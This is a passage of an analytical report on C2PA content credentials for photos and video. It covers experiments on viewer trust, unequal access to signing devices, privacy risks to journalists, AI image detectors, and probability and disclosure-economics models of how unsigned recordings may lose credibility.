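Credentials were most useful for exposing composites, which are pictures assembled from several others. Participants could open the history and see the originals, and their trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points. A valid credential did little to raise trust in an honest picture. An incomplete history can have an innocent cause, but it lowered trust in honest posts by half a point. An invalid one lowered it by more than a point, and real platforms break valid records by accident when they compress an upload. These findings support Young and colleagues' advice to show the public only high-confidence results.

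Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Changing the icon's design, or calling it "Content History" instead of "Content Credentials", made no detectable difference. Two of the five researchers worked for Adobe and one for the BBC. Both organisations are founders of C2PA, so the team had little reason to look for unflattering results. However, people rated the same posts twice, and some may have changed their answers because they guessed the experiment's purpose.

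The largest and most favourable test is *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw three article previews from a widely trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. In Britain, for example, these were the BBC and *The Sun*. The pictures had no credential, a logo only, a summary of the source, or full details that included how the outlet had verified the picture.

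Compared with no credential, the logo raised trust in the outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the summary by 0.29 and the full details by 0.50. The logo alone had no effect in the United States. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones, and the effect did not depend on the participant's age, politics or general trust in the media. This suggests that credentials can also influence people who do not already trust the press.

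Several features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be on a real news site. The details appeared beneath each picture, so nobody had to click to see them. Most of the articles covered business and finance, which rarely make people angry. Before rating the outlet, participants also said whether it was clear who had made each picture, where it came from and how it had been verified. Those questions drew attention to missing information that people shown pictures without credentials might never have noticed. Part of the difference may therefore come from unsigned pictures looking worse rather than signed ones looking better.

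The BBC has attached credentials to some of the pictures and videos that its verification team checks, and a drop-down panel shows the details. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reports that 83 percent of 1,200 users who answered questions about the trial said they trusted the media more, but these users had chosen to respond and were describing their own reactions. The BBC's quantitative research found a "primarily neutral" effect on trust, with some gains among people who don't use the BBC.

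Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues report in *Media Provenance* that when the BBC showed pictures without provenance information, people trusted those taken by members of the public more than stock or professional photographs. With provenance information, people trusted all three kinds equally. A bystander's video may therefore start with an advantage, which it could lose if professional pictures carry credentials and the video does not.

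### A missing experiment

None of these experiments tests that possibility. Feng and colleagues put a credential on every post in the second round. Trattner and colleagues showed signed and unsigned pictures in separate sets from different outlets. In February 2026, Young and colleagues listed people's response to a mixture of content with and without provenance among the subjects that still need research. No experiment yet appears to have shown viewers signed and unsigned genuine pictures together.

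Such an experiment would be simple to run. Three groups would see the same twenty genuine news photographs, with credentials on none of them for the first group, five for the second and fifteen for the third. The researchers would then compare how far each group believed the five photographs that had no credentials in any group. If belief in those five fell as the number of credentials rose, Tom's copy of the photograph would become less believable only because other people's copies were signed. The size of that fall is probably the most important unknown in forecasting how credentials will affect ordinary witnesses.

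The evidence suggests that trust in unmarked media would fall only slightly at first. Participants in the feed experiment trusted a valid credential only 0.08 points more when there were faulty ones nearby, so even a visible difference between icons had little effect. Bank customers in the padlock studies did not notice when a security mark disappeared. People would probably have to see a notice such as "origin unknown", or learn from experience that real news pictures always have an icon, before they trusted a photograph less for lacking one.

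### How many people notice the marks

There appears to be no representative survey of how many people recognise the Content Credentials icon or have ever opened a credential. The nearest evidence concerns AI labels. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held online discussions with 18 people, most of them unusually interested in technology. Most said that AI labels had not played a significant part in their online lives, and some had never heard of them. Only a few mentioned that a file can carry data about its origin, and some were surprised that a screenshot removes that data.

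People like the idea of labels and provenance information much more than they use them. About 76 percent of the survey participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. In a BBC survey of 200 people, 89 percent agreed that provenance information about pictures was useful. This approval is weak evidence of a trust norm, and none of these studies measured what people thought others did or expected of them.

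### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in the questions they asked. Trattner and colleagues asked the same people several questions about the same credentials, all on seven-point scales. Full details raised ratings of how clear the picture's origin was by 2.01 points, the picture's credibility by 0.77 and trust in the outlet by 0.50. The effect is smaller for questions further from what the credential describes. AI labels follow a similar pattern. They clearly lower belief that a picture shows a real event, have mixed effects on belief in the accompanying claim, and did not change the policy opinions that Gallegos and colleagues measured.

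Attention to labels varies just as widely. In the policy experiment, 94.6 percent of the participants who were told that an AI had written the message believed that it had. In the British news experiment, only about half of those shown an AI label said that the picture was AI-generated. A label that people don't take in can't change much, and a real feed has far more distractions than a single article.

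A label's wording and the other pictures people see probably matter too, though their effects are hard to separate. In December 2023 Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations among Americans, half the drop the German experiment later found for the same wording. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. The American participants saw only manipulated pictures, while the German participants also saw genuine ones. By the time of the German experiment, the public had also had another sixteen months to get used to AI images, so the same experiment might give a different result today.

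### What surveys cannot show about lasting habits

Most of these experiments took participants between 8 and 15 minutes, which is long enough to measure a first reaction but not the formation of a norm. Participants answer a questionnaire alone, so they can't ask a friend where a clip came from and don't risk embarrassment by sharing a false one. They also pay more attention than usual because their task is to judge whether each post is true.

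People also learn what a mark means through experience, as they did with the padlock. Most participants in a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues thought that even occasional wrong labels would make users lose trust in a labelling system. Yet the participants who saw faulty labels kept relying on them, probably because they could not tell which ones were wrong. On a real platform, people discover mistakes over months as they argue about them. Trust could then fall suddenly, or people could stop looking at the labels.

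The experiments also leave out how people adapt to marks. Forgers can remove them, politicians can point out that an item lacks one, and newspapers can advertise their own. The liar's dividend experiments have the same limitation, since each participant read only one denial.

A field trial like Chrome's test of company names would be much more informative. A news site could show credentials to a random half of its readers for a year and record who opened them, who shared the pictures and who came back to the site. Norway would be a good place to run one, because a project led by Media Cluster Norway set out to bring the C2PA standard to 80 percent of the country's newsrooms by the end of 2026. Researchers there could also ask readers once a year whether they think other people check credentials.

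## Who can sign, who can check and who is believed

Norwegian newsrooms have a national project to help them sign their pictures. A bystander in Lagos with a four-year-old phone has no such help, so her genuine footage of a police beating will reach viewers unsigned. Critics expect gaps like this to divide society once credentials are common. Some people can't sign what they record, some would be in danger if they did, and some can't check what others have signed. If viewers come to expect credentials, all of them could lose out, much as honest landowners without charters did under Edward I.

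### What it takes to sign

The simplest way to sign a photograph is to buy a device that does it automatically. Google's Pixel 10 signs by default and launched at $799, but only about 1 percent of the world's smartphones are Google's, and the company officially sells them in only a few dozen countries, most of them rich. Roughly half of the smartphones sold in Africa come from Transsion, the Chinese company behind Tecno, Itel and Infinix, and many of them cost less than $200. The only phones in a July list of products that use Content Credentials (IPTC, 2026) are from Google and Samsung, and Samsung signs only AI edits. No public figures appear to exist for the share of phones in each region that can sign, but it is probably close to zero in most poor countries.

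Professional cameras cost more and come with restrictions. Canon's EOS R5 Mark II and EOS R1 cost about $4,300 and $6,300 at launch, and IPTC describes their signing system as meant specifically for news organisations. According to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a study for the American research group World Privacy Forum, Sony planned to offer signing on some cameras only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. A freelancer could therefore own a camera with signing built in but be unable to use it. Apple's sensor signing was also unavailable to buyers in China and the European Union at launch.

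Publishers and software makers face a different set of costs, because a record can now contain two signatures. The camera or program that makes the record signs it with one certificate. A publisher that wants its own name in the record adds a statement signed with a second certificate, under rules from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

| Who wants to sign | What they need | Main cost | Who decides |
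|---|---|---|---|
| A bystander | A phone or camera that signs | The device | The manufacturer |
| The maker of a free camera app | C2PA's approval and a signing certificate | Passing the evaluation | C2PA |
| A small news site | Approved software and an identity certificate | Staff time, plus hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year | IPTC, for its list of news publishers |

Staff time is the larger obstacle for news sites. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a news organisation that was among the first to adopt C2PA. Its photo-import software deleted the credentials until the vendor agreed to change it. Its publishing system still removes them, so readers never see the credentials the newsroom worked to preserve. A local paper with two reporters could hardly manage even that much. Yet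 Schellmann and colleagues suspect that local outlets have more to gain than famous ones, whose names readers already know.

C2PA publishes open-source tools that anyone can use to create a signed record, but DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, warns that checking tools will treat the record as trusted only if the product that created it has passed C2PA's technical and legal review. This rule matters to projects such as ProofMode, a set of tools with a signing camera app that the Guardian Project has developed since 2013 with the human rights group WITNESS and the design group Okthanks. Kaye and Dixon cite Ingo Boltz, an election specialist who tested credentials on an election observation mission and warned that viewers would see an "unknown" origin on pictures whose certificates were not on the list, and would distrust them. An unrecognised signature could then be worse than no signature.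 In the study by Feng and colleagues, an incomplete history lowered trust even in honest posts.

Signing may become cheap, as web certificates did. Leo Grove, who runs the certificate company SSL.com, argues in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that standards stall when only large companies can afford them. He has announced free one-year signing certificates, each with up to 10,000 trusted timestamps, for products that pass a review. The offer does not include the separate certificate that identifies the publisher. Let's Encrypt could give web certificates to everyone because software can check in seconds who controls a web address. Reviewing a camera app takes people much longer, but one approved app could serve millions of users, so the cost per user would be tiny.

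So price probably won't be a lasting barrier for ordinary photographers. California's rule for new devices in 2028 should speed adoption, although a phone sold in 2027 could still be in use, second-hand, well into the 2030s. Inequality between C2PA's two security levels may last longer. Grove's free certificates are for the lower level, and the higher one needs protected hardware that cheap phones may lack. If courts or newsrooms come to prefer the higher level, signatures from cheap phones will count for less.

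### Who keeps the lists

Somebody also has to decide whose signatures count. C2PA's steering committee consists of Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, the advertising group Publicis and the provenance software maker Truepic. According to Kaye and Dixon, a seat costs $27,000, and only members with a seat can approve the final version of a standard. More than 400 other organisations belong to C2PA without that power.

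Kaye and Dixon complained in 2025 that the criteria for joining the trust list were not public, and that C2PA had said very little about how its conformance programme would test applicants. C2PA now publishes a list of approved products, which partly answers the complaint. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, an article for *Fortune*, reports that they also fear viewers will dismiss small outlets and independent journalists who are missing from the lists. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* includes a related risk, that a market for credentialed media will exclude marginalised communities and smaller media, either because they lack the tools or because privacy concerns keep them from using the tools consistently.

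IPTC decides which news publishers go on its list, and CAWG requires every compliant checking tool to support that list. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its output and its company, and IPTC approves or refuses it. Because IPTC doesn't judge whether applicants publish the truth, it has less room to exclude outlets for their politics. The company questions could still be awkward for a news site run from exile, whose staff may have good reasons not to register a company under their own names.

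The members' commercial interests also affect what viewers see. Schellmann and colleagues point out that verification experts have long asked social media companies to keep the data attached to uploads, but the companies on the steering committee have chosen not to. WITNESS, which has taken part in C2PA's work, describes the coalition as mainly technology and news companies. Its *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* recommends including civil society groups in the process and continuing to oversee a standard after its publication. These recommendations seem right, because most of the harms that critics fear would come from how companies and governments use the standard.

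### Anonymity or credibility

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which describes seven fictional scenarios in which credentials expose people. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, but nobody told her that the software attaches those details to every file she exports unless she turns this off in an advanced menu. Late in the production she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name.

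Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide who made a file. In another scenario, a human rights organisation uses a particular program to sign its published work under its own name. In a war zone it removes the name to protect its staff, but the record still shows which program made the file. Few people in the region use that program, and the organisation's own archive shows that it does, so a hostile government can work out who filmed the footage.

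Governments could also demand names openly. WITNESS points out that a law could require journalists to register before their work can carry a valid credential, with no change to the standard. C2PA's own harms assessment, quoted by Kaye and Dixon, warns that if countries issue signing certificates to all citizens, governments could use them to persecute journalists. In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Mike Masnick quotes the WITNESS report and adds that such demands would fit easily with the growing number of laws on age and identity checks.

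Checking media can also expose the viewer. If a checking tool contacts an outside server to look up a certificate or a stored record, the server may log the viewer's internet address, the time and the item being checked. Someone who checks a banned video could therefore leave evidence that they watched it.

C2PA's defenders reply that nobody has to include a name, and under the standard that is true. In January 2024 C2PA removed identifiable people and organisations from its core rules, and CAWG took over the work on identity a month later. CAWG's rules let an intermediary confirm who somebody is, using a social media account or a document such as a driving licence, and attach that identity to the person's files, but this is optional.

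How well credentials protect people's privacy depends on the software. Google gives the Pixel 10 a new signing key for every photograph, so nobody can link two pictures to the same phone through their signatures. TikTok opts its users in to credentials automatically, according to Goldman. C2PA lets people delete details such as location, but Kaye and Dixon found that they cannot delete the record of edits, and that the file will show that something is missing. A watermark may also lead to an older stored copy that still contains the deleted details. IPTC says many tools do not yet support deletion well, so for now it advises publishers to remove every incoming record and attach a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for.

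That advice protects a source who has a publisher. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, says "you can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity" and proposes that the source prove their identity privately to a trusted organisation, which then signs in public. He overstates the conflict, because a phone's signature can show that a camera took a picture without showing who held it, as the Pixel's does. Anonymity conflicts with credibility mainly when viewers want to judge the witness as well as the picture.

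Cryptography could help even there. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer of human rights abuses who wants to show that she works for a major news agency. The agency does not want to be able to identify her, because a government could then force it to. One way to do this is a ring signature, which cryptographers have known about since 2001:

1. The agency publishes a list of its photographers' public keys.
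2. The photographer's software combines her secret key with everybody else's public keys to sign the picture.
3. A checking tool confirms that somebody on the list signed it, but nobody, including the agency, can tell who.

C2PA would have to add such a scheme to the ones it permits. The scheme would also work badly if the agency had only two photographers in the country, for the same reason that the program revealed the human rights organisation.

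Schellmann and colleagues report that some news organisations, fearing surveillance, deliberately give photographers devices that do not sign when sending them into hostile places. Their pictures then appear as unverified next to signed ones from safer assignments. This practice is better evidence of a real choice between safety and credibility than the fictional scenarios are. A missing signature does little harm to a picture's credibility today, because hardly any news pictures are signed. If most were, pictures from the most dangerous places would look the least reliable.

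### Who can check

In principle, a viewer can use an AI company's own detector to check whether its tools made a picture. California law has required large AI companies to provide one since August 2026. That month, WITNESS and the publication Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The two organisations ran 243 tests in all, and only one of the six detectors they found recognised every image made by its own company's AI.

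Suppose Tom's cousin sends him a suspicious picture. He could upload it to six detection websites, get six negative answers and still know very little. The picture might come from one of the other seven companies, from a small tool that nobody tested, or from a company whose own detector missed it. A positive answer would be much more useful, but few people would check six websites for one picture.

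Professionals have more ways to check an item. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which establishes whether it shows what people say it shows. It advises journalists to treat each tool as one part of a longer process and never as the final judge of whether an item is real. A reporter with an unsigned video of the beating might run several detectors, match the buildings to a street map, compare the shadows with the stated time and look for other witnesses. Schellmann and colleagues say that few organisations beyond the largest and best-funded can afford this work. Reporters at their workshop also found detectors' scores hard to use, since a 70 percent chance that a picture is genuine is not enough for an editor to print it.

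Even when specialists identify a fake, they may do so only after it has spread. In early July 2026, a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely on social media. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) recounts that detection tools eventually identified it from an invisible watermark. The watermark did not help anyone who saw the picture in its first hours and never saw the correction.

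Skill makes a large difference to checking in general. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 45 historians, undergraduates and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers quickly left each site to see what others said about it, while many of the historians and students stayed and trusted professional-looking logos. Age may matter too. Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker found that during the 2016 American election, Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest adults. But people share articles for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that older people are worse at checking. Trattner and colleagues found that the effect of credentials did not vary with age.

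There seems to be little research on how people check credentials in different languages. Software can translate the standard terms in a credential, such as "cropped", but captions and publishers' explanations come in whatever language the publisher uses. The icon shows the Latin letters "cr", which stand for an English phrase.

Social networks could check credentials automatically so that ordinary people don't have to, just as browsers check certificates for people who have never heard of them. That would remove most of the skill gap, and it would arrive faster than new phones because a platform can update everybody's app in a week. Credentials also display information next to the picture that a fact-checker would otherwise have to look up. But software cannot settle whether the named source is reliable, so somebody still has to judge that.

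### Who is believed

Even if every phone signed and every app displayed the result, people would still disagree about which signers to trust. *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (Quinn, 2025), a presentation by IPTC's managing director, lists two problems for C2PA to address: people who misrepresent publishers, and distrust of the news. As evidence of the second, it cites a 2024 Reuters Institute survey in which only 40 percent of people across 47 markets trusted most news. Credentials are well suited to the first problem, since a forger can't easily sign as the BBC. They help much less with the second, because people who distrust the BBC usually don't think someone else is impersonating it.

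Trust in news varies widely by country. The institute's 2025 report again put the average at 40 percent, but found 67 percent in Finland and 22 percent in Greece and Hungary. A signed picture from a news organisation will therefore initially be much more credible in Helsinki than in Athens, even if people in both cities use the same phones.

In the United States, trust in the news media divides along party lines. Gallup's 2025 figure for trust in the mass media was 28 percent overall, but 51 percent among Democrats, 27 percent among independents and 8 percent among Republicans. That autumn, the Pew Research Center asked a milder question, whether people had at least some trust in information from national news organisations. Counting people who lean towards each party, 69 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans said they did. The wording greatly affects the reported level of trust,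 but both surveys show a wide gap between the parties.

In another Pew survey, from 2025, more than half of Republicans trusted Fox News and most Democrats distrusted it, while the pattern was reversed for CNN. Schellmann and colleagues argue that trust has moved rather than disappeared, with many audiences turning from newspapers to individual creators who answer their questions and respond to critics in public. Creators can sign their work too, since CAWG's rules cover individuals as well as companies. Fox, CNN and a popular podcaster could therefore publish opposing accounts of the same demonstration, all with valid signatures.

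Credentials might even widen this gap. A reader who distrusts a newspaper may see its photograph on social media without knowing where it came from, and judge it on what it shows. If a credential names the newspaper, he may reject the photograph for that reason, even though he has a phone and knows how to check the credential.

The experiment by Trattner and colleagues is some evidence against this, since credentials helped the less trusted outlets too. But its articles were mostly about business, and a picture of a policeman striking a demonstrator would be a much harder test. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) accepts that belief depends on emotion, reputation and much else, yet still calls provenance necessary infrastructure. That is a fair position if the goal is to hold publishers to account, but it gives little reason to expect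 their audiences to agree with each other.

### Telling the two divisions apart

Unequal access and partisan distrust could each lead half the country to reject a genuine recording. Cheaper phones might let more witnesses sign their recordings, and a more balanced press might reduce distrust, but neither remedy would solve the other problem. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| What to look at | If access is the main divide | If trust in sources is the main divide |
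|---|---|---|
| Who believes a signed news picture | People whose apps show the credential, whatever their party | People whose party trusts the publisher |
| What happens when everyone gets a checking tool | The gap shrinks | The gap stays or widens |
| What happens when the credential names a camera but no publisher | Little changes | The parties disagree less |
| How viewers treat a bystander's unsigned video | People used to credentials doubt it, whatever their party | People accept or reject it according to whom it embarrasses |

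An experiment could test most of this at once. Researchers would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and show them the same genuine news agency photographs, which outlets on both sides had published. Some participants would see no credential, some would see one that named only the camera, and the rest would see one that also named either Fox or CNN. If belief rose by the same amount in both parties whichever credential people saw, that would suggest the main problem was a lack of proof. If the camera credential raised belief but adding a publisher's name split it along party lines, the problem would be distrust of the publisher. The camera-only group matters most for policy, because a rise in belief there would mean that a phone's credential could persuade people who trust no newspaper that a picture is genuine.

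Present evidence suggests that distrust of sources divides Americans politically more than unequal access to credentials does. The gap between the parties in Gallup's survey of trust in the press is already 43 points, while unequal access can hardly have had any effect, because only about half a percent of news images have a credential. The party gap may still overstate how much people disagree about particular recordings, since both sides at the trial over Rodney King's beating accepted the tape as genuine. Unequal access probably matters more for the bystander in Lagos. Her viewers may have no opinion of her, so a missing credential could count against her more than it would against a newspaper with loyal readers.

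## Forecasts of trust in signed and unsigned media to 2035

Viewers will hold a missing credential against the bystander in Lagos only if they come to expect one. How much they should do so depends on what share of genuine recordings reach viewers signed and what share of fakes reach them labelled. Simple probability can turn those two shares into a figure for how much a careful viewer should trust an unsigned recording. Real viewers' trust will differ from that figure, often by a lot, but the calculation shows which changes over the next nine years would matter most.

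### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose 1,000 pictures of public events reach a viewer, of which 800 are genuine and 200 are fakes that AI made or altered to look like real events. A picture is unmarked if it has neither a credential of origin nor an AI label. If all 1,000 are unmarked, the viewer should be 80 percent confident that any one of them is genuine. If half of the genuine pictures then start to arrive signed with a credential, 400 genuine pictures and 200 fakes remain unmarked. The viewer's confidence in an unmarked picture should fall to 400 out of 600, or 67 percent, even though the 400 genuine ones have not changed.

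Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the general version. Let *g* be the genuine share of all pictures, *q* the coverage of genuine ones and *m* the share of fakes that arrive with an AI label. Then

P(genuine given unmarked) = *g*(1 − *q*) / [*g*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *m*)].

The table keeps *g* at 0.8 and changes the other two.

| Coverage of genuine pictures | No fakes labelled | A third labelled | Two thirds labelled |
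|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Signing genuine pictures lowers the trust that unmarked ones deserve, and labelling fakes raises it. If *g* is the share of pictures that are genuine, *q* the share of genuine pictures that are signed, and *m* the share of fakes that are labelled, the odds that an unmarked picture is genuine are *g*/(1 − *g*) multiplied by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*). The two effects cancel when *q* equals *m*. If *g* and *m* stay fixed, raising *q* from 90 to 95 percent halves the odds, as does raising it from 0 to 50 percent. Most of the harm to unsigned photographs would therefore come late, after years in which signing had seemed to barely affect people who didn't sign.

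People who set out to deceive strip the labels, so a viewer looking at a disputed picture should use the first column. Labels also help only if people see them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of how platforms label AI content under EU law, found that 60 percent of the AI labels on Instagram and 82 percent of those on YouTube were directly visible, while the rest were in the post's description. If those figures hold for the files in Indicator's March audit, about 8 percent of AI items on Instagram and 40 percent on YouTube had a directly visible label.

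Nobody has a good estimate of *g* for pictures. The same audit judged 177 of 500 posts to be at least partly AI-made or manipulated, but it found posts by searching for keywords, some of them about AI, so the true share of such posts is probably lower. *g* also varies with the source and the content. It should be close to 1 for a news agency's photographs and far lower for sensational clips from unknown accounts.

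### Fakes with valid signatures

The formula so far assumes that no fake has a valid credential of origin, which the Nikon forgery disproves. Let *f* be the share of fakes that arrive with one. The chance that a signed picture is genuine is then

*gq* / [*gq* + (1 − *g*)*f*].

If coverage is 50 percent and forgers get valid signatures on 5 percent of fakes, the viewer in the example sees 400 genuine signed pictures and 10 fake ones, so about 98 percent of signed pictures are still genuine. The genuine share of unsigned pictures rises very slightly, to 68 percent, because the 10 signed fakes are no longer in that group.

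At low coverage the same forgers do much more damage. If only 1 percent of genuine pictures are signed, the viewer sees 8 genuine signed pictures and the same 10 fakes, so a signed picture is more likely to be fake than real. When no fakes carry AI labels, a credential makes a picture more likely to be genuine only if *q* is larger than *f*. Coverage of news images is now about half of one percent, so very few successful forgeries would make a credential worthless as evidence. Forgers have had little reason to fake credentials because few viewers look at them. That protection will weaken as people start to rely on credentials, and Young and colleagues are right to insist that checking tools update their lists of trusted signers after every incident.

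### Two groups of witnesses

Judging unmarked recordings by average signing coverage can lead viewers to trust some groups too little. For example, two groups might film equally often and be equally honest, so *g* is 0.8 for both. In one, 90 percent of genuine recordings arrive signed, because people there have new phones and use apps that keep the record. In the other, 10 percent do. Nobody labels fakes. A viewer who can't tell which group an unmarked recording came from should put the probability that it is genuine at 0.67, the figure for an average coverage of 50 percent. The correct probability is 0.78 for a recording from the second group and only 0.29 for one from the first.

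Honest witnesses in the second group lose 11 points of credibility because of how other people's phones work. Nine out of ten genuine recordings without a credential come from this group, so its members make up nearly all of the honest witnesses affected. In practice, viewers are likely to make a worse mistake, because people learn what is normal from what they usually see. A viewer in a place where almost everything arrives signed might give the Lagos video a credibility of 0.29 when it deserves 0.78.

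Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person by a group's average because information about the person is missing. An employer who can't test applicants might turn down a good one because others from the same school did badly. Here the group is everyone whose recording lacks a credential. Knowing more about the witness's background would usually help her, because a viewer who knew that hardly any phones in her city, Lagos, can sign recordings would have no reason to hold the missing credential against her. But knowing where she was from would hurt her if the viewer also believed, rightly or wrongly, that videos from Lagos were more often fake.

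Such judgements can also be self-fulfilling. If half of the second group's honest but unsigned witnesses stop posting because nobody believes them, while forgers continue, the right figure for an unmarked recording falls from 0.67 to 0.52. Viewers would then be right to trust such recordings less, though their own suspicion would have caused the change.

### What economics predicts about silence

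The formula takes *q* as given, but people choose whether to sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed how sellers behave when they can prove the quality of their goods and choose whether to do so. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who may report or conceal each fact about his product but cannot lie about it, because the buyer can verify what he reports or the law punishes false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, her best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable. His best reply is to disclose everything.

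For example, an inspector gives each of ten used cars a certificate with a different score from 1 to 10, and each car's dealer may show or hide it.

1. If everyone hides the certificate, buyers assume an average car, worth 5.5. Dealers with scores of 6 or more do better by showing theirs.
2. The hidden cars now average 3, so the dealers with 4 and 5 show theirs too.
3. The remaining cars average 2, and the dealer with a 3 speaks up. The dealer with a 2 soon follows.
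4. Only the worst car is left, and buyers know what its dealer's silence means.

The economic theory of unravelling predicts that a moderate level of photo signing will not last. Newspapers with genuine pictures will sign them to avoid being judged by the average unsigned picture. That average will then fall, and others will follow until almost everyone with genuine pictures signs them.

The analogy breaks down because every dealer has a certificate he could show, while a bystander with an old phone has none. Later economists found that unravelling stops if disclosure burdens the seller, or if buyers can't be sure that the seller has anything to disclose. Both conditions hold for pictures. Signing can endanger a photographer in a hostile country, and an unmarked picture may come from a forger, from someone whose phone can't sign, or from an app that strips credentials. A viewer who applied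 Milgrom's extreme scepticism would give all of these zero, but the formula gives unmarked pictures 0.29 even when coverage is 90 percent. People who say that a missing credential "means" a fake are using Milgrom's conclusion without his assumptions. Milgrom also assumes that the salesman cannot lie, but a camera will sign a photograph of a screen.

### How real viewers depart from the arithmetic

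Experiments suggest that people are not sceptical enough to start the unravelling. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to disclose private information and others guess what it was. Those with good news disclosed it, those with bad news mostly kept quiet, and many of the guessers failed to infer that silence meant bad news. The people with the information predicted this fairly accurately, and they withheld more when they thought the guessers were more gullible. Guessers were too trusting without repeated feedback about their mistakes, and social media users usually lack such feedback because few ever learn whether a clip was genuine.

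A newsroom or platform can make the same calculation. If managers think readers won't think less of them for a missing credential, they will not spend money on keeping it. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a business doesn't disclose information. That is good advice for restaurants that don't post their hygiene scores, but it could do harm if applied to photographs, because teaching people to distrust unsigned pictures would hurt witnesses who had no way to sign theirs.

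The experiments on AI labels allow a rough guess at the shortfall. In the German study, belief in unlabelled pictures rose by about 2 points, although the arithmetic justified a rise of 17. If viewers responded as weakly to credentials, belief in unsigned pictures would fall by 1 to 2 points instead of 13 at 50 percent coverage, and by about 6 instead of 51 at 90 percent. However, people who see credentials every day for years might respond more strongly than participants in a short survey.

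People also react more strongly to a visible notice than the formula predicts, as they did to incomplete credentials. A platform that labeled unsigned pictures "origin unknown" could therefore cause a large drop in trust when coverage justified only a small one. Many viewers judge political recordings first by who benefits, so their estimate of *g* may be near 1 for a video that embarrasses the other party and near 0 for one that embarrasses their own. Evidence about coverage will hardly change either estimate.

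### How earlier forecasts did

Two well-known forecasts are old enough to judge. For *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (Anderson and Rainie, 2017), the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, scholars and others whether changes meant to reduce lies online would improve the information environment over the next ten years. Pew invited more than 8,000 people, and 1,116 answered. Of these, 51 percent expected no improvement and 49 percent expected improvement.

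Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. If the 49 percent is treated as the group's probability of improvement, its score will be 0.24 if things have not improved when the ten years end in the summer of 2027, and 0.26 if they have. Either way, the forecast is about as accurate as always saying 50 percent. There is also no agreed way to decide the outcome, because the question named no measure of the information environment.

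Some of the written answers were better than the vote. One theme was that a small part of society would find, and perhaps pay for, reliable information while "chaos will reign" among everyone else, much like the division that critics of credentials now fear. Another, raised years before anyone signed a photograph under C2PA's standard, was that the most effective technical remedies would threaten privacy and anonymity. The sociologist Richard Lachmann expected engineers to build systems that flag unreliable information and many Americans to ignore them. Nobody attached a probability to these predictions, so it is impossible to say how much credit they deserve, and it is easy to pick the good ones out of a thousand answers in hindsight.

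The other forecast is that 90 percent of online content would be synthetic by 2026. It reached a wide audience through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency. The report attributes the forecast to "experts", and its only footnote for the claim is *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick. In an UnHerd article that seems to date from late 2020, Schick wrote that some experts expected 90 percent of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years. In a podcast interview published in 2021 (Wiblin and Harris, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*), she gave the figure as up to 90 percent of audiovisual content by the end of the decade and called it a "punchy stat".

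So a guess about video, with a date anywhere from 2025 to 2030, became a police agency's estimate for all online content by 2026. Schick did not name the experts in the article or the interview. One may have been Victor Riparbelli, who runs Synthesia, an AI video company that Schick praised in the same interview. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting around 2020 that 95 percent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He concedes that the current share is hard to measure but expects it to come close to 95 percent in the coming years.

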